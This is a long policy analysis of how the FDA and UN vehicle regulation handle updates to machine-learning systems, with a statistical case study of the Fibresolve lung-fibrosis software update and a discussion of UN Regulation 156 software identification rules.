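Some devices appear in more than one row. Even if all 22 unspecified changes were retraining, the share of retrained devices would be below 7%. The count leaves out changes that makers considered too small to need a new submission, but retraining should rarely be that small.

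Wu and colleagues' data end before the final guidance, so they cover only the old system and can't show whether plans have changed it. Their method will also work less well in the future, because it finds updates through new submissions, which plans are meant to make unnecessary. The 2019 proposal would have had makers send the FDA periodic reports. Under the 2024 guidance, a maker documents each change in its own quality system and summarizes past changes if it later files a new submission. Outsiders will mostly depend on labeling and on what companies choose to publish. For example, the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, published *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*.

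### Why so few makers use plans

Cost is one plausible explanation. A plan spares the maker a new submission, but the maker still has to collect data, have experts label it, run the tests and document everything. Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would leave much of the expense in place, and that companies with few customers may not be able to afford regular updates. None of these studies measured what a plan costs or saves. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, which counts against the idea that only large, experienced companies can manage the process.

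There is better evidence for narrow scope. The most common update in Wu and colleagues' records was a new prediction task, such as extending a fracture detector from wrists to ankles and elbows, which a plan generally can't cover. In one of the guidance's examples, a maker whose software checks the placement of feeding tubes on chest X-rays needs a new submission to add detection of collapsed lungs, even though the new function is as accurate as the old one. In another, a maker needs one just to advertise better results in a group of children whom its device already covers, because the plan didn't list that change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative products often can't foresee them.

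The scope of the plans can't explain why makers so rarely retrain, because the plans are meant to allow retraining on new data for the same patients. Many makers may see little reason to do it. A new function helps sell a device, while a retrained model that keeps its old accuracy looks the same to customers. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that many devices are only a few years old and their performance has not yet declined badly, and that no rule defines when a maker must retrain or who should notice the need.

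Wu and colleagues estimated that only about 35% of devices receive any update within seven years. A maker that doesn't expect to update its device would waste money on a plan. But the old rules made every retraining expensive, so some makers that didn't update might have done so if it had been easier. The rise in 2025 suggests that unfamiliarity also played a part and is partly wearing off.

On this evidence, weak commercial demand for retraining and the narrow scope of plans together explain more of the low use of plans than cost alone. But all of these studies rely on FDA documents rather than surveys of the companies, and Dabek and colleagues attribute the low use to "unidentified barriers." If weak demand is the main cause, making plans easier to obtain will lead to few more retrained devices, and the FDA would achieve more by requiring manufacturers to check for drift.

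### Generative AI

As of June 10, 2026, the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices, but none appeared to be based on generative AI, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions. In March it gave breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed development and review, to a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI. Its advisory committee on digital health had discussed generative AI at two meetings.

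The Congressional Research Service lists several difficulties with generative models, which may perform differently in different settings, invent content, or be trained on data that nobody outside the developer can examine. Some people have proposed regulating them less like devices and more like health care providers.

A change control plan would be harder to write for such a product. The software that flags misplaced feeding tubes has one task, and a test can score it as right or wrong. A chatbot's answers cover an open range of subjects, so the maker would have to decide which to test and who judges whether an answer is acceptable. If the maker builds on another company's model, it could list "move to the supplier's next release" as a planned change, but would struggle to describe the effects specifically enough for the FDA to assess them. The maker would also need to pin the model to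 a fixed version so that the supplier's updates don't change the product automatically.

### Monitoring after sale

Testing before each update doesn't show how a device performs in hospitals, and the FDA's rules on monitoring that performance are much weaker than its rules on testing. Under section 515C, the agency may require a maker to give notice if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. In its guidance, the FDA says it "anticipates" that makers will monitor safety and performance, and asks whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, but it sets no minimum for either. The FDA doesn't generally require makers to run surveillance studies of 510(k) devices after sale, according to Wu and colleagues. In the radiology study, none of the public summaries included continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

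Makers have to report adverse events, but *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, points out that gradual decline isn't a reportable event. Software might detect 90% of cancers when a hospital installs it and 85% two years later, after the hospital has bought new scanners. If the hospital sees 200 cancers a year, the software now misses ten more a year than before. Radiologists will catch some of these. The rest are spread over the year and look like ordinary missed diagnoses, so no single case gives anyone reason to suspect the software. Detecting the decline requires comparing the software's results with later confirmed diagnoses, and neither the hospital nor the maker has a clear duty to do that.

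Some in the industry want looser control of updates instead. The FDA recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review. The exemption would have let makers update these devices without a new submission or a plan. The radiology study interprets the denial as a sign that the agency prefers to manage updates through plans.

The FDA asked the public in September 2025 how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices and took comments until December. In the agency's funding for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave it 90 days to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after they enter use. GAO had already recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the powers it lacks and tell Congress.

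## Fibresolve: one AI update made under an FDA plan

Fibresolve is software that reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its maker, the California company IMVARIA, developed a second version under a predetermined change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients and found the second slightly better. Their figures are detailed enough to work out how much a test of this size can establish about one update, and what could go wrong if a company relied on such tests for a long series of updates.

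### What changed in version 2

Doctors have to tell IPF apart from more than 200 other lung diseases because patients with IPF get drugs that slow the scarring, while several of the other diseases call for drugs that suppress the immune system. A surgical biopsy can help settle the diagnosis, but at least 2% to 3% of patients die within 30 days of one, according to *Clinical Utility of an FDA-Authorized Artificial Intelligence Imaging Platform* (Tambe, Boente and colleagues, 2026). Fibresolve gives one of two results, "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive," and an inconclusive result does not rule out IPF.

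Version 1, which the FDA authorized in 2024 through the De Novo process, used only the scan. The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan came with the original authorization, but the FDA's clearance letter (2025) shows that IMVARIA got it in November 2025, through a 510(k) notification that used version 1 as the predicate. The plan therefore needed its own submission, as an ordinary application for version 2 would have, so IMVARIA begins to save applications only with version 3.

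The 510(k) summary names age, sex and lung function tests as possible new inputs, so the FDA knew fairly precisely what changes to expect. Version 2 uses age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. IMVARIA kept the old model, added a second one that uses the scan and these three inputs, and combined the two. If any of the three is missing, the software uses version 1.

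The company changed the model's design and inputs but trained the new version on the same group of patients as the old one. The update therefore provides no evidence of how well a plan handles retraining on new data.

### Three more patients

Of the 300 patients in the test, 83 had IPF and 217 had another lung disease. Specialists had diagnosed the patients, with tissue samples for 95% of them. Specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom the software does not flag.

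| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients flagged, of 83 (sensitivity) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients not flagged, of 217 (specificity) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Correct results, of 300 | 222 | 228 |

The gain of 3.6 points in sensitivity amounts to three more patients correctly identified. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 cases (96.7%). In each of the other 10, one version was right and the other wrong. Version 2 was right six more times overall, so it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones.

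Those two regressions were one missed case of IPF and one false alarm. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues don't list them, but their confidence intervals for the changes in sensitivity and specificity both extend slightly below zero. Given how they calculated the intervals, version 2 must have misclassified at least one patient with IPF and at least one without it whom the previous version had classified correctly.

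The two versions disagreed on five of the IPF patients, and version 2 was right about four of them. If the versions were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, version 2 would do at least this well 19% of the time. Its net gain of three patients is weak evidence of an improvement, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that the differences are not statistically significant.

The reported p-value of 1.00 for the paired comparison makes the versions look more alike than they are. Each version flagged 63 patients, so a test that compares only the number flagged gives 1.00. The update corrected eight errors and introduced two new ones, and a test of which version was right more often gives a p-value of about 0.11.

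The improvement is smaller on the scans the FDA allows for Fibresolve, which have slices no thicker than 3 millimeters. Only 137 of the 300 patients had such a scan. Among them, version 2 found 23 of the 40 patients with IPF and version 1 found 22. The versions disagreed on seven of the 137 patients, and version 2 was right on three more than version 1, so it corrected five of version 1's errors and made two new ones. Both of the update's regressions were therefore on scans the FDA allows.

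Lung capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so version 2 used version 1's model for them and gave the same answer. Including them pulls any difference between the versions toward zero, which makes it easier to show that version 2 is no worse. The effect is small with 29 patients, but it would grow if clinics often left out the measurement.

### What the non-inferiority test allows

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that a new version is worse than the old one by at least a set margin. The new version passes only if the data make that assumption implausible, so it doesn't have to be shown to be better. IMVARIA's plan set the margin at 10 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

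To apply the test, the team drew a random sample of patients from the study group, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and calculated the difference between the versions. They repeated this 3,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from -1.2 to +9.1 points for sensitivity and from -0.5 to +3.7 points for specificity. Both lower ends are well above -10, so version 2 passed. The sensitivity range corresponds to version 2 detecting between one fewer and about seven more of the 83 IPF patients than the earlier version.

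If the result had been reversed, with the new version finding 31 IPF patients and the old one 34, the interval would have run from -9.1 to +1.2 points, and the new version would still have passed.

The plan also requires each update to meet the same statistical standards as the original device, and the study includes a test of whether sensitivity is significantly above a fixed minimum of 30%. A version that found 31 of 83 patients (37.3%) would have passed the comparison but failed this test, with a p-value of about 0.09.

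The margin has a weak basis. IMVARIA derived it from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. Version 1's sensitivity was 41.0%, with an interval from 31.0% to 51.7%, so the lower end is 10 points down. The interval is that wide because the study had few IPF patients. By the same reasoning, a study half the size would have justified a looser margin, because its interval would have been wider. The margin is not based on how many missed patients doctors would accept, and a 10-point drop equals about a quarter of the cases that version 1 finds.

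A tighter margin requires many more patients. The versions disagreed on 6% of IPF patients, so by the formula in the previous section, a 10-point margin requires about 37 IPF patients and a 2-point margin about 930. If 28% of patients have IPF, as in this cohort, the company would need about 3,400 patients in total for the 2-point margin. It had only 369 candidates for the 300 places in the original study.

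### Losses that add up over several updates

A margin that is acceptable for one update can be far too generous for a series of them. This could happen if each new version of Fibresolve truly lost 3 points of sensitivity and the company compared it only with the previous version.

| Version | True sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | – | – |
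| 2 | 38% | -3 | -3 |
| 3 | 35% | -3 | -6 |
| 4 | 32% | -3 | -9 |
| 5 | 29% | -3 | -12 |
| 6 | 26% | -3 | -15 |

With 83 IPF patients and the same rate of disagreement as in the real test, each of these updates would have about a five in six chance of passing. The chance that all five pass at the first attempt is about 40%. If they all passed, the software would find 26 of every 100 IPF patients, down from 41. That 15-point loss is more than the margin allows for any single update.

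A comparison with version 1 would prevent this. Version 5 is 12 points below version 1, so it would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The company would probably have to stop earlier, because version 4, at 9 points below, would have less than a 10% chance of passing.

Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for AI devices in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), soon after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper. They required each update to be better than the reference version on sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

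In the first simulation, the maker kept proposing versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching the two measures each time. Each proposal looked like a reasonable trade, but every two proposals lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.

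| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a cap on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the previous version failed in the first simulation, as in the Fibresolve example. In the second simulation, comparing only with the original version did badly because the original model was weak. Almost any update beat it, and the policy approved about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier gains. A comparison with the original protects the original level of performance but not any improvement since. If version 2 of Fibresolve really is better, a version 3 that fell back to the old level would still pass a comparison with the original.

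The last policy in the table tests each candidate against every approved version, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits wrong approvals caused by repeated testing. If a company submits 20 bad versions and each has a 5% chance of being approved, the chance that at least one is approved is 64%. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore gave the company a fixed allowance for wrong approvals within a moving window of time, and each new test uses up part of it.

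The strict policy also delays good updates. When every proposal in the simulation was a real improvement of 4 points, specificity averaged 75.3% under this policy and 77.0% when the maker compared each proposal only with the last version. Feng, Emerson and Simon concluded that their strict policy can't control errors indefinitely without greatly delaying good updates. They suggested that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

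Their guarantees also assume that the patients stay the same. In a simulation where the better version kept changing with time, the strict policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, below the 71.2% the maker would have got by never updating. This problem is awkward for regulators because changing patients are a main reason to update a model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) starts from it.

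Some updates are designed so that they cannot add false positives. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers software that judges whether two drug products are equivalent. It proves that the limit on errors for a fixed reference analysis also holds for any new version that declares products equivalent only where the reference does. A version that adds a check that can only veto a finding of equivalence qualifies, but one that drops outlying patients from the data does not. By the same logic, an update to Fibresolve that could only withdraw positive results could not add false alarms, though it might miss more IPF. Version 2 was not such an update, because it flagged five patients whom version 1 had not.

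According to the public summary of IMVARIA's plan, an updated version must be equivalent to "the prior version" and meet the original statistical standards. For version 2, the prior version was the original, so the wording made no difference, but it would matter for version 3. The FDA's general guidance recommends comparing an update with both the prior and original versions, but the summary doesn't state whether this plan does.

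The fixed minimum would limit how much sensitivity Fibresolve could lose, since its sensitivity is already close to 30%. It would be much less protective for a device that detected 95% of cases and had a minimum of 80%, which could lose 3 points four times and still be above the minimum.

### Testing on the same patients again

Running both versions on the same patients is efficient, but if developers keep reusing the same group, a new version can look better by chance. Suppose IMVARIA trained 20 candidates for version 3, none of them truly better than version 2, and each disagreed with version 2 on five of the 83 IPF patients at random. Any one candidate would have a 19% chance of appearing to find at least three more patients than version 2, and the best of the 20 would have a 98% chance. If the company released that candidate, the apparent gain would vanish in the next group of patients.

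Nothing in the study suggests that this happened with version 2. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a single change specified in advance, and no patient in the test group was also in the training group. According to the FDA's review of version 1, the test patients also came from different hospitals than the training patients. This follows a recommendation by FDA staff in Petrick, Chen and colleagues' *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) to separate training and test data by site, or at least by time.

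Even with this kind of separation, developers can learn about the test patients through the scores. In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) showed in simulations that an algorithm can overfit to a test set, meaning it becomes tuned to the set's quirks, even when developers see only one overall score each time. Gossmann and Sahiner have both worked at the FDA, and their group tested a remedy called Thresholdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015).

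Thresholdout hides the exact test score from developers. It compares a model's scores on the training and test data. If the two are close, it reports the training score. Otherwise, it reports the test score with random noise added. In the simulations, this greatly reduced the overfitting but made the reported results slightly less precise.

The guarantees behind such methods require very large data sets, which medical companies rarely have. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, looked for a method that works with fewer patients. Four of the six researchers were at the FDA. In their scheme, developers learn only whether an update passed.

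Even if developers learn only whether an update passed or failed, they will use that result to choose the next one. After one result there are two possible next updates, after two results there are four, and a series of five updates has 31 possible tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance equally among these tests, leaving 0.16% for each. With ten updates there are 1,023 possible tests, and the standard of proof becomes almost impossible to meet.

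The team made the correction less severe in two ways. When an update passes, they carry its share of the error allowance over to later tests. They also account for how similar successive versions are, since two models that give nearly the same answers are not two independent chances for a bad update to pass by luck. In their experiments, the new methods approved substantially more good updates than the simple correction while still controlling the error rate.

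IMVARIA's study reports results by age, sex, scanner maker and lung function. For example, both versions found only 11.8% of the IPF patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the predicted value. Doctors need this information, but the developers of version 3 can read it too, and each published detail makes the same 300 patients less useful as a test of that version. The company would do better to test version 3 on patients whose results nobody has seen.

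There is evidence that reuse does less harm than the theory predicts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Scores were generally lower on the new sets, but the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and the researchers found little or no overfitting from reuse. But those benchmarks each have at least 10,000 test images, and luck plays a much larger part with 83 patients. A regulator also needs to know a model's actual sensitivity, not just its ranking, and the scores in these experiments did fall.

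### An old cohort and today's patients

The scans in the test date from 2005 to 2018. In its review of version 1, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA warned that the results might not hold for modern scanners. It also disagreed with how IMVARIA had defined success, which used an easy comparison for both sensitivity and specificity. The company compared sensitivity with that of an expert panel that was told to count only definite cases and found 13% of the IPF patients. The same panel scored 96% on specificity, but for that measure the company used a fixed target of 80%.

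The FDA still authorized the software for its "small probable benefit," and ordered a study of how it performed on modern scans once it was on the market. The change control plan then applied the original device's statistical standards to later versions, so version 2 had to meet success criteria that the agency had criticized.

Tambe and colleagues followed the use of version 1 at 47 medical centers from July 2024 to June 2026. Their 209 patients differ markedly from the test group:

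| | Test group | Patients in routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 62 | 73 |
| Lung capacity, as a share of the predicted value | Above 75% in about a third of patients | Median 84% |
| Flagged by version 1 | 21% | 42.6% |

More than half of the routine patients with a recorded lung capacity were in the range where both versions had missed nearly nine out of ten IPF cases in the test. Version 1 still flagged patients twice as often as it had in the test. Doctors may be ordering the software mainly for patients who already look likely to have IPF, or it may be producing more false alarms on newer scans. Tambe and colleagues measured changes in treatment and biopsy use, which can't show which explanation is right.

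Such differences could affect version 2 more than version 1, because version 2 uses age and lung capacity directly. It may have learned links between age and IPF that don't hold in a group whose median age is 11 years higher. The test on the old cohort can't rule this out, because its intervals account for the small number of patients but not for differences between patient groups.

Some of the researchers who compared the two versions work for IMVARIA, including its chief executive, Joshua Reicher. The company keeps the full design and training procedure private and provides results for individual patients only on request, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. The update was also a favorable case for a change control plan because it kept the old model inside the new one, added three inputs that doctors already use, and changed the answer for 3.3% of patients. Running version 2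 on the modern scans that the FDA ordered IMVARIA to collect for version 1 would be a better test.

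## UN Regulation 156 and vehicle software updates

Under the UN rules for cars, a public authority approves the maker's procedure for handling updates, and the maker then decides which updates the authority needs to see. A carmaker that retrains the model behind its lane-keeping function is therefore the first to judge whether the car's approval still holds. Under an FDA plan, by contrast, the agency approves a list of changes to one product. Allen pointed to the UN approach when he proposed approving the retraining process for autonomous weapons.

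### How a car gets approved

Before a car goes on sale in Germany or Japan, a public authority approves its design under dozens of separate regulations, each covering one function or property, such as braking, steering or noise. For each regulation, the maker provides technical documents and a representative car, and a test organization appointed by the authority (the "technical service") checks them. If the car passes, the authority issues an approval, and the maker must build every later car to match. A small mark on the car, the letter E in a circle with a number beside it, shows which country granted the approval (E4 is the Netherlands).

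Countries write the common regulations at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29. Under a 1958 agreement, an approval one country grants under a UN regulation is valid in the other countries that apply that regulation. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, is not part of the agreement.

Type approval is based on the assumption that a car stays as the factory built it, apart from wear and repairs. But a maker can now send new steering software over the air to a million cars in one night, after which they may no longer match the approved design. Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, also described a legal gap. Type approval law covers the design, while national registration law covers the individual car on the road, and countries had not yet harmonized their laws to let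 makers change approved functions after registration. Zastrow works for the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international association of carmakers.

### Certifying the maker's update system

WP.29 adopted Regulation 156 in June 2020 to close a gap in the vehicle approval rules, and it took effect in January 2021. The original text, which Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces, applies to cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. It defines software as "digital data and instruction," and an update as a package that moves software to a new version, including a change of settings. The rule therefore covers retrained weights, which are digital data, and changes to an alarm threshold, which is a setting. It has no separate provisions for machine-learned systems.

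The vehicle maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the set of procedures by which it prepares, checks, records and delivers updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the United Kingdom's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes this as a very different approach from conventional regulations, because the agency's staff audit the management system and interview the people involved. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate, but if the certificate expires, the vehicle approvals that depend on it remain valid.

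The authority then tests a car of each vehicle type to confirm that the maker has put the documented measures in place before approving the type with regard to updates. In the EU, the requirement has applied since July 7, 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers change approved characteristics after registration.

The certified procedures must let the maker identify every software version in a regulated system, with a checksum or similar code that reveals tampering. They must also let the maker identify which other systems depend on the updated system and list the individual cars that will receive the update. For each update, the maker records its purpose, the functions it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that it passed its tests.

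A carmaker that follows Regulation 156 keeps a record that identifies the software in the car before and after each update. This is better than anything Lugo and Davis found in the Pentagon's rules. But the required record does not include the data used to train a model, so investigators could identify the faulty version without learning why it was faulty.

### The number that ties software to an approval

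Regulation 156 also introduced the RX software identification number, or RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, for example, so the R79SWIN identifies the software that matters for a car's steering approval. The maker keeps a register of the software versions and checksums that belong to each number. Anyone with suitable equipment can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. If the car doesn't store the number, they can read the software versions instead.

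The maker changes an RXSWIN only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. A bug fix that doesn't affect the approval changes the software version but not the RXSWIN. Two cars with the same R79SWIN can therefore run different steering software.

Zastrow's slides give the example of a car with steering approval 00322, extension 00, and R79SWIN 0023. The maker writes new steering software that affects compliance with Regulation 79, so the maker applies to the authority, which grants extension 01. The new software carries the number 0024, and the maker notifies the authorities that the software may go into cars already on the road. At the car's next periodic inspection, the inspector can read the number and check that the software is authorized.

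### A map update and a retrained model

This procedure depends on the maker's initial decision about whether an update affects an approval. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), which covers India's version of the rule, reproduces guidance from the UN working group on the subject. If the update has no effect on any approved system, the maker can release it without contacting the authority, provided the maker documents the change and delivers it safely. If the update "may or will" affect one, the maker must seek an extension or new approval first. The authority later audits a sample of the maker's records to check whether the maker's decisions were sound.

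Suppose a maker sends its cars a map with new roads. If only the navigation screen uses the map, no approved function changes, and the maker records the update and releases it. The update could affect an approved function if lane-keeping also uses the map to decide where it may operate. If the map mislabeled a country road as a highway, lane-keeping would then switch on in the wrong place. Engineers should find this link when they check dependencies between systems, because the map and the steering software exchange data through an interface they can look up.

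The same maker then retrains its lane-keeping model on images of worn road markings after drivers complain. The function, the camera, the permitted speeds and the limits on steering force stay the same.

| Question for the maker | Map for the navigation screen | Retrained lane-keeping model |
|---|---|---|
| Could it affect an approved function? | No | Yes, steering |
| Does it alter a value declared for the approval? | No | No |
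| Do the old test results still cover the car? | Yes | Disputable |
| Does the maker contact the authority before release? | No | Depends on the previous answer |
| Does the R79SWIN change? | No | Only if the approval changes |

The regulation requires the maker to consider whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification." The maker could argue that the technical service tested a lane-keeping function with these limits and that the updated car would pass the same tests. The authority could reply that the technical service tested a different model. Both readings are reasonable, and the regulation doesn't specify which is correct. The words "may or will" in the guidance favor applying for an extension, since a maker can rarely rule out that retraining has affected steering. But the maker makes the first assessment, and it saves time and money if it decides that the test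 results still cover the vehicle.

Repeating the official tests might also fail to show whether an update made the system worse. Suppose the approval test consists of ten runs through different curves, and the old model drifts out of its lane on 1% of such curves and the new one on 3%. The old model has a 90% chance of passing all ten runs, and the new one has a 74% chance. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 runs. An authority that receives an application also doesn't have to order new tests, because UN regulations generally let it accept the change based on the documents or ask for a further test report.

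The later audit is unlikely to catch an update that the maker wrongly judged not to affect type approval. If the maker released 40 updates in three years and misjudged one, auditors who checked eight records at random would have a 20% chance of picking that one. Its record would show that the update was meant to improve performance on worn markings and had passed the maker's tests. The auditors would learn nothing about regressions unless the maker had compared the versions case by case, or they asked it to.

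### Safe installation and notice to the driver

Regulation 156 is most specific about installation. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start installing only if it has enough power to finish the update and to recover if the update fails. If installing while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must ensure that the car cannot be driven during installation. Updates that need a skilled step, such as recalibrating a sensor, may proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process.

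The recovery rule applies to failed installations. It doesn't cover a lane-keeping model that installs correctly but steers worse than the previous version, and the regulation doesn't require the maker to keep the old version ready for that case.

Before an update, the maker must be able to tell the vehicle's user its purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long it will take, what won't work in the meantime and how to install it safely. Afterward the user must be able to learn whether it succeeded and what changed. A notice for the retrained model might truthfully say that lane keeping now works better on worn markings, without warning the driver about a curve that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. The regulation defines "vehicle user" broadly enough to include a technician or one of the maker's employees, so the notice may not reach the person who drives the car.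 The regulation also doesn't require the owner's consent to the update.

### What the certificate covers

The forms in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) show how narrow the approval is. The maker signs a declaration that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained." The approval form has entries for the make, type, factories, certificate number and test report, and a yes-or-no entry for over-the-air updates, but none for how well any function of the car works.

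Regulation 156 certifies a procedure and a record. The maker must confirm that each update has passed verification and validation, but the regulation specifies no test cases, passing score, non-inferiority margin or comparison with the previous version. An FDA plan normally specifies these in advance. But Regulation 156 covers every update to every regulated function, including updates that nobody foresaw when the authority approved the car.

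A strict authority could ask for more. The maker must show that its software testing methods are "appropriate," and for a learned system, an auditor could reject a method that only compares average scores. The guidance on dependencies is less helpful. It says the maker should consider every system that has an interface with the updated one, though it notes that "there are limits in how far a process could cover interdependencies." This approach works between the steering computer and the brakes, but the side effects of retraining arise within one model, where there are no interfaces to trace.

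### The rules that test how the car drives

Evidence about behavior comes from the regulations for particular functions. Three of these regulations cover software that steers the car, and a fourth was awaiting adoption in early December 2026.

| Regulation | Function | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | Steering, including lane-keeping assistance | In force |
| 157 | Automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and hands back control on request | In force since 2021 |
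| 171 | Driver control assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching | In force since 2024 |
| 185 (draft) | Automated driving systems | WP.29 adopted it in June 2026, and the period for objections was still running |

Regulations 157 and 171 combine an audit of the maker's safety documents with tests on a track and on public roads. These requirements can catch failures that a change procedure misses. For example, *UN R157* (2025), a record on the vehicle rulemaking tracker GlobalAutoRegs, describes a 2025 supplement that limits routine lane changes under Regulation 157 to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. If a retrained model judged approaching speeds less accurately, the car could break this rule despite the maker's perfect update records.

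The technical service's track tests provide evidence only about the version tested. Regulation 156 leaves it to the manufacturer to assess when the tests must be repeated. If the manufacturer concludes that ten successive retrainings leave the approval unaffected, the authority's own evidence on the eleventh model still comes from the first.

The draft regulation on automated driving, which WP.29 adopted on June 24, 2026, takes a broader approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that it is based on a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. WP.29 also prepared a parallel technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that is open to countries without type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026),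 the parallel regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, as well as monitoring and reporting after deployment.

A safety case suits a learned system better than a fixed list of track tests, because the maker has to explain why its evidence covers the situations it didn't test. After each retraining, the maker would have to check whether that explanation still holds. Monitoring could also reveal regressions that the tests missed, provided the maker records which version each car was running at the time.

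As of early December, no country could grant approvals under the new regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30 and gave them six months to object, so it can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. Objections from more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement would block it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its drafters expect at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

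### The 2026 amendments and the dispute over the number

In the original Regulation 156, the RXSWIN was optional. A carmaker could instead declare its cars' software versions to the authority and renew the declaration at each change. In November 2025, WP.29 voted 42 to 0 for the 01 series of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which became binding on June 4, 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). The amendments make the RXSWIN mandatory, and governments and carmakers have since disagreed about what the requirement involves.

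One dispute is over how many software identification numbers (RXSWINs) a car needs. Under the interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a maker that updates registered cars must assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses during the update, except for systems it never plans to update. An assessment of new steering software may also have to consider braking and speed limiters, so most electronically controlled functions could need their own number. The document also proposes ending the duty to declare each version change, which would remove one of the few ways an authority learns of updates that the maker considers harmless.

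The number also has to appear in the other regulations to work properly. A proposal would add it to 13 of them, including those on braking, steering and driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), OICA doubted at a February 2026 meeting that this would add much and warned of circular references, while France wanted to go ahead. In September the responsible WP.29 group postponed the proposal to its next session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations*, 2026). Meanwhile, Japan has asked whether a manufacturer may make an update that affects an approval at all if the relevant regulation doesn't refer to the numbering rules.

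Japan's other main question, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, is whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the maker's register. Suppose the Dutch authority approves a car whose learned lane-keeping system starts to fail on Japanese roads. A Japanese inspector can read the R79SWIN in the car, but without the register can't tell which versions of the model the number covers, or whether the maker has retrained it since the approval.

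Authority over the maker can also be split. Germany reported a case in which one country's authority certified the maker's update system and another's approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. It proposed that the same authority certify the system and approve the vehicle. The United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, since one management system covers a whole company. By May 2026 both countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal on the issue.

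Older cars cause a different problem, because the regulations change while the cars stay on the road. In June 2026, Regulations 79, 157 and 171 were on the list of rules that WP.29 might amend, according to the Council of the EU. A maker may want to update a car that met earlier rules but not the current ones, or a car it no longer builds. Approvals exist to permit production, so it wasn't clear that a maker could extend one after production ended. The pending proposal would let makers seek separate approvals for the software in registered and new cars. For approval purposes, it would also treat production as continuing while the maker still obtains extensions for updates. Without such a rule, a maker could find it easier to leave a drifting AI model in a ten-year-old car than to replace the model.

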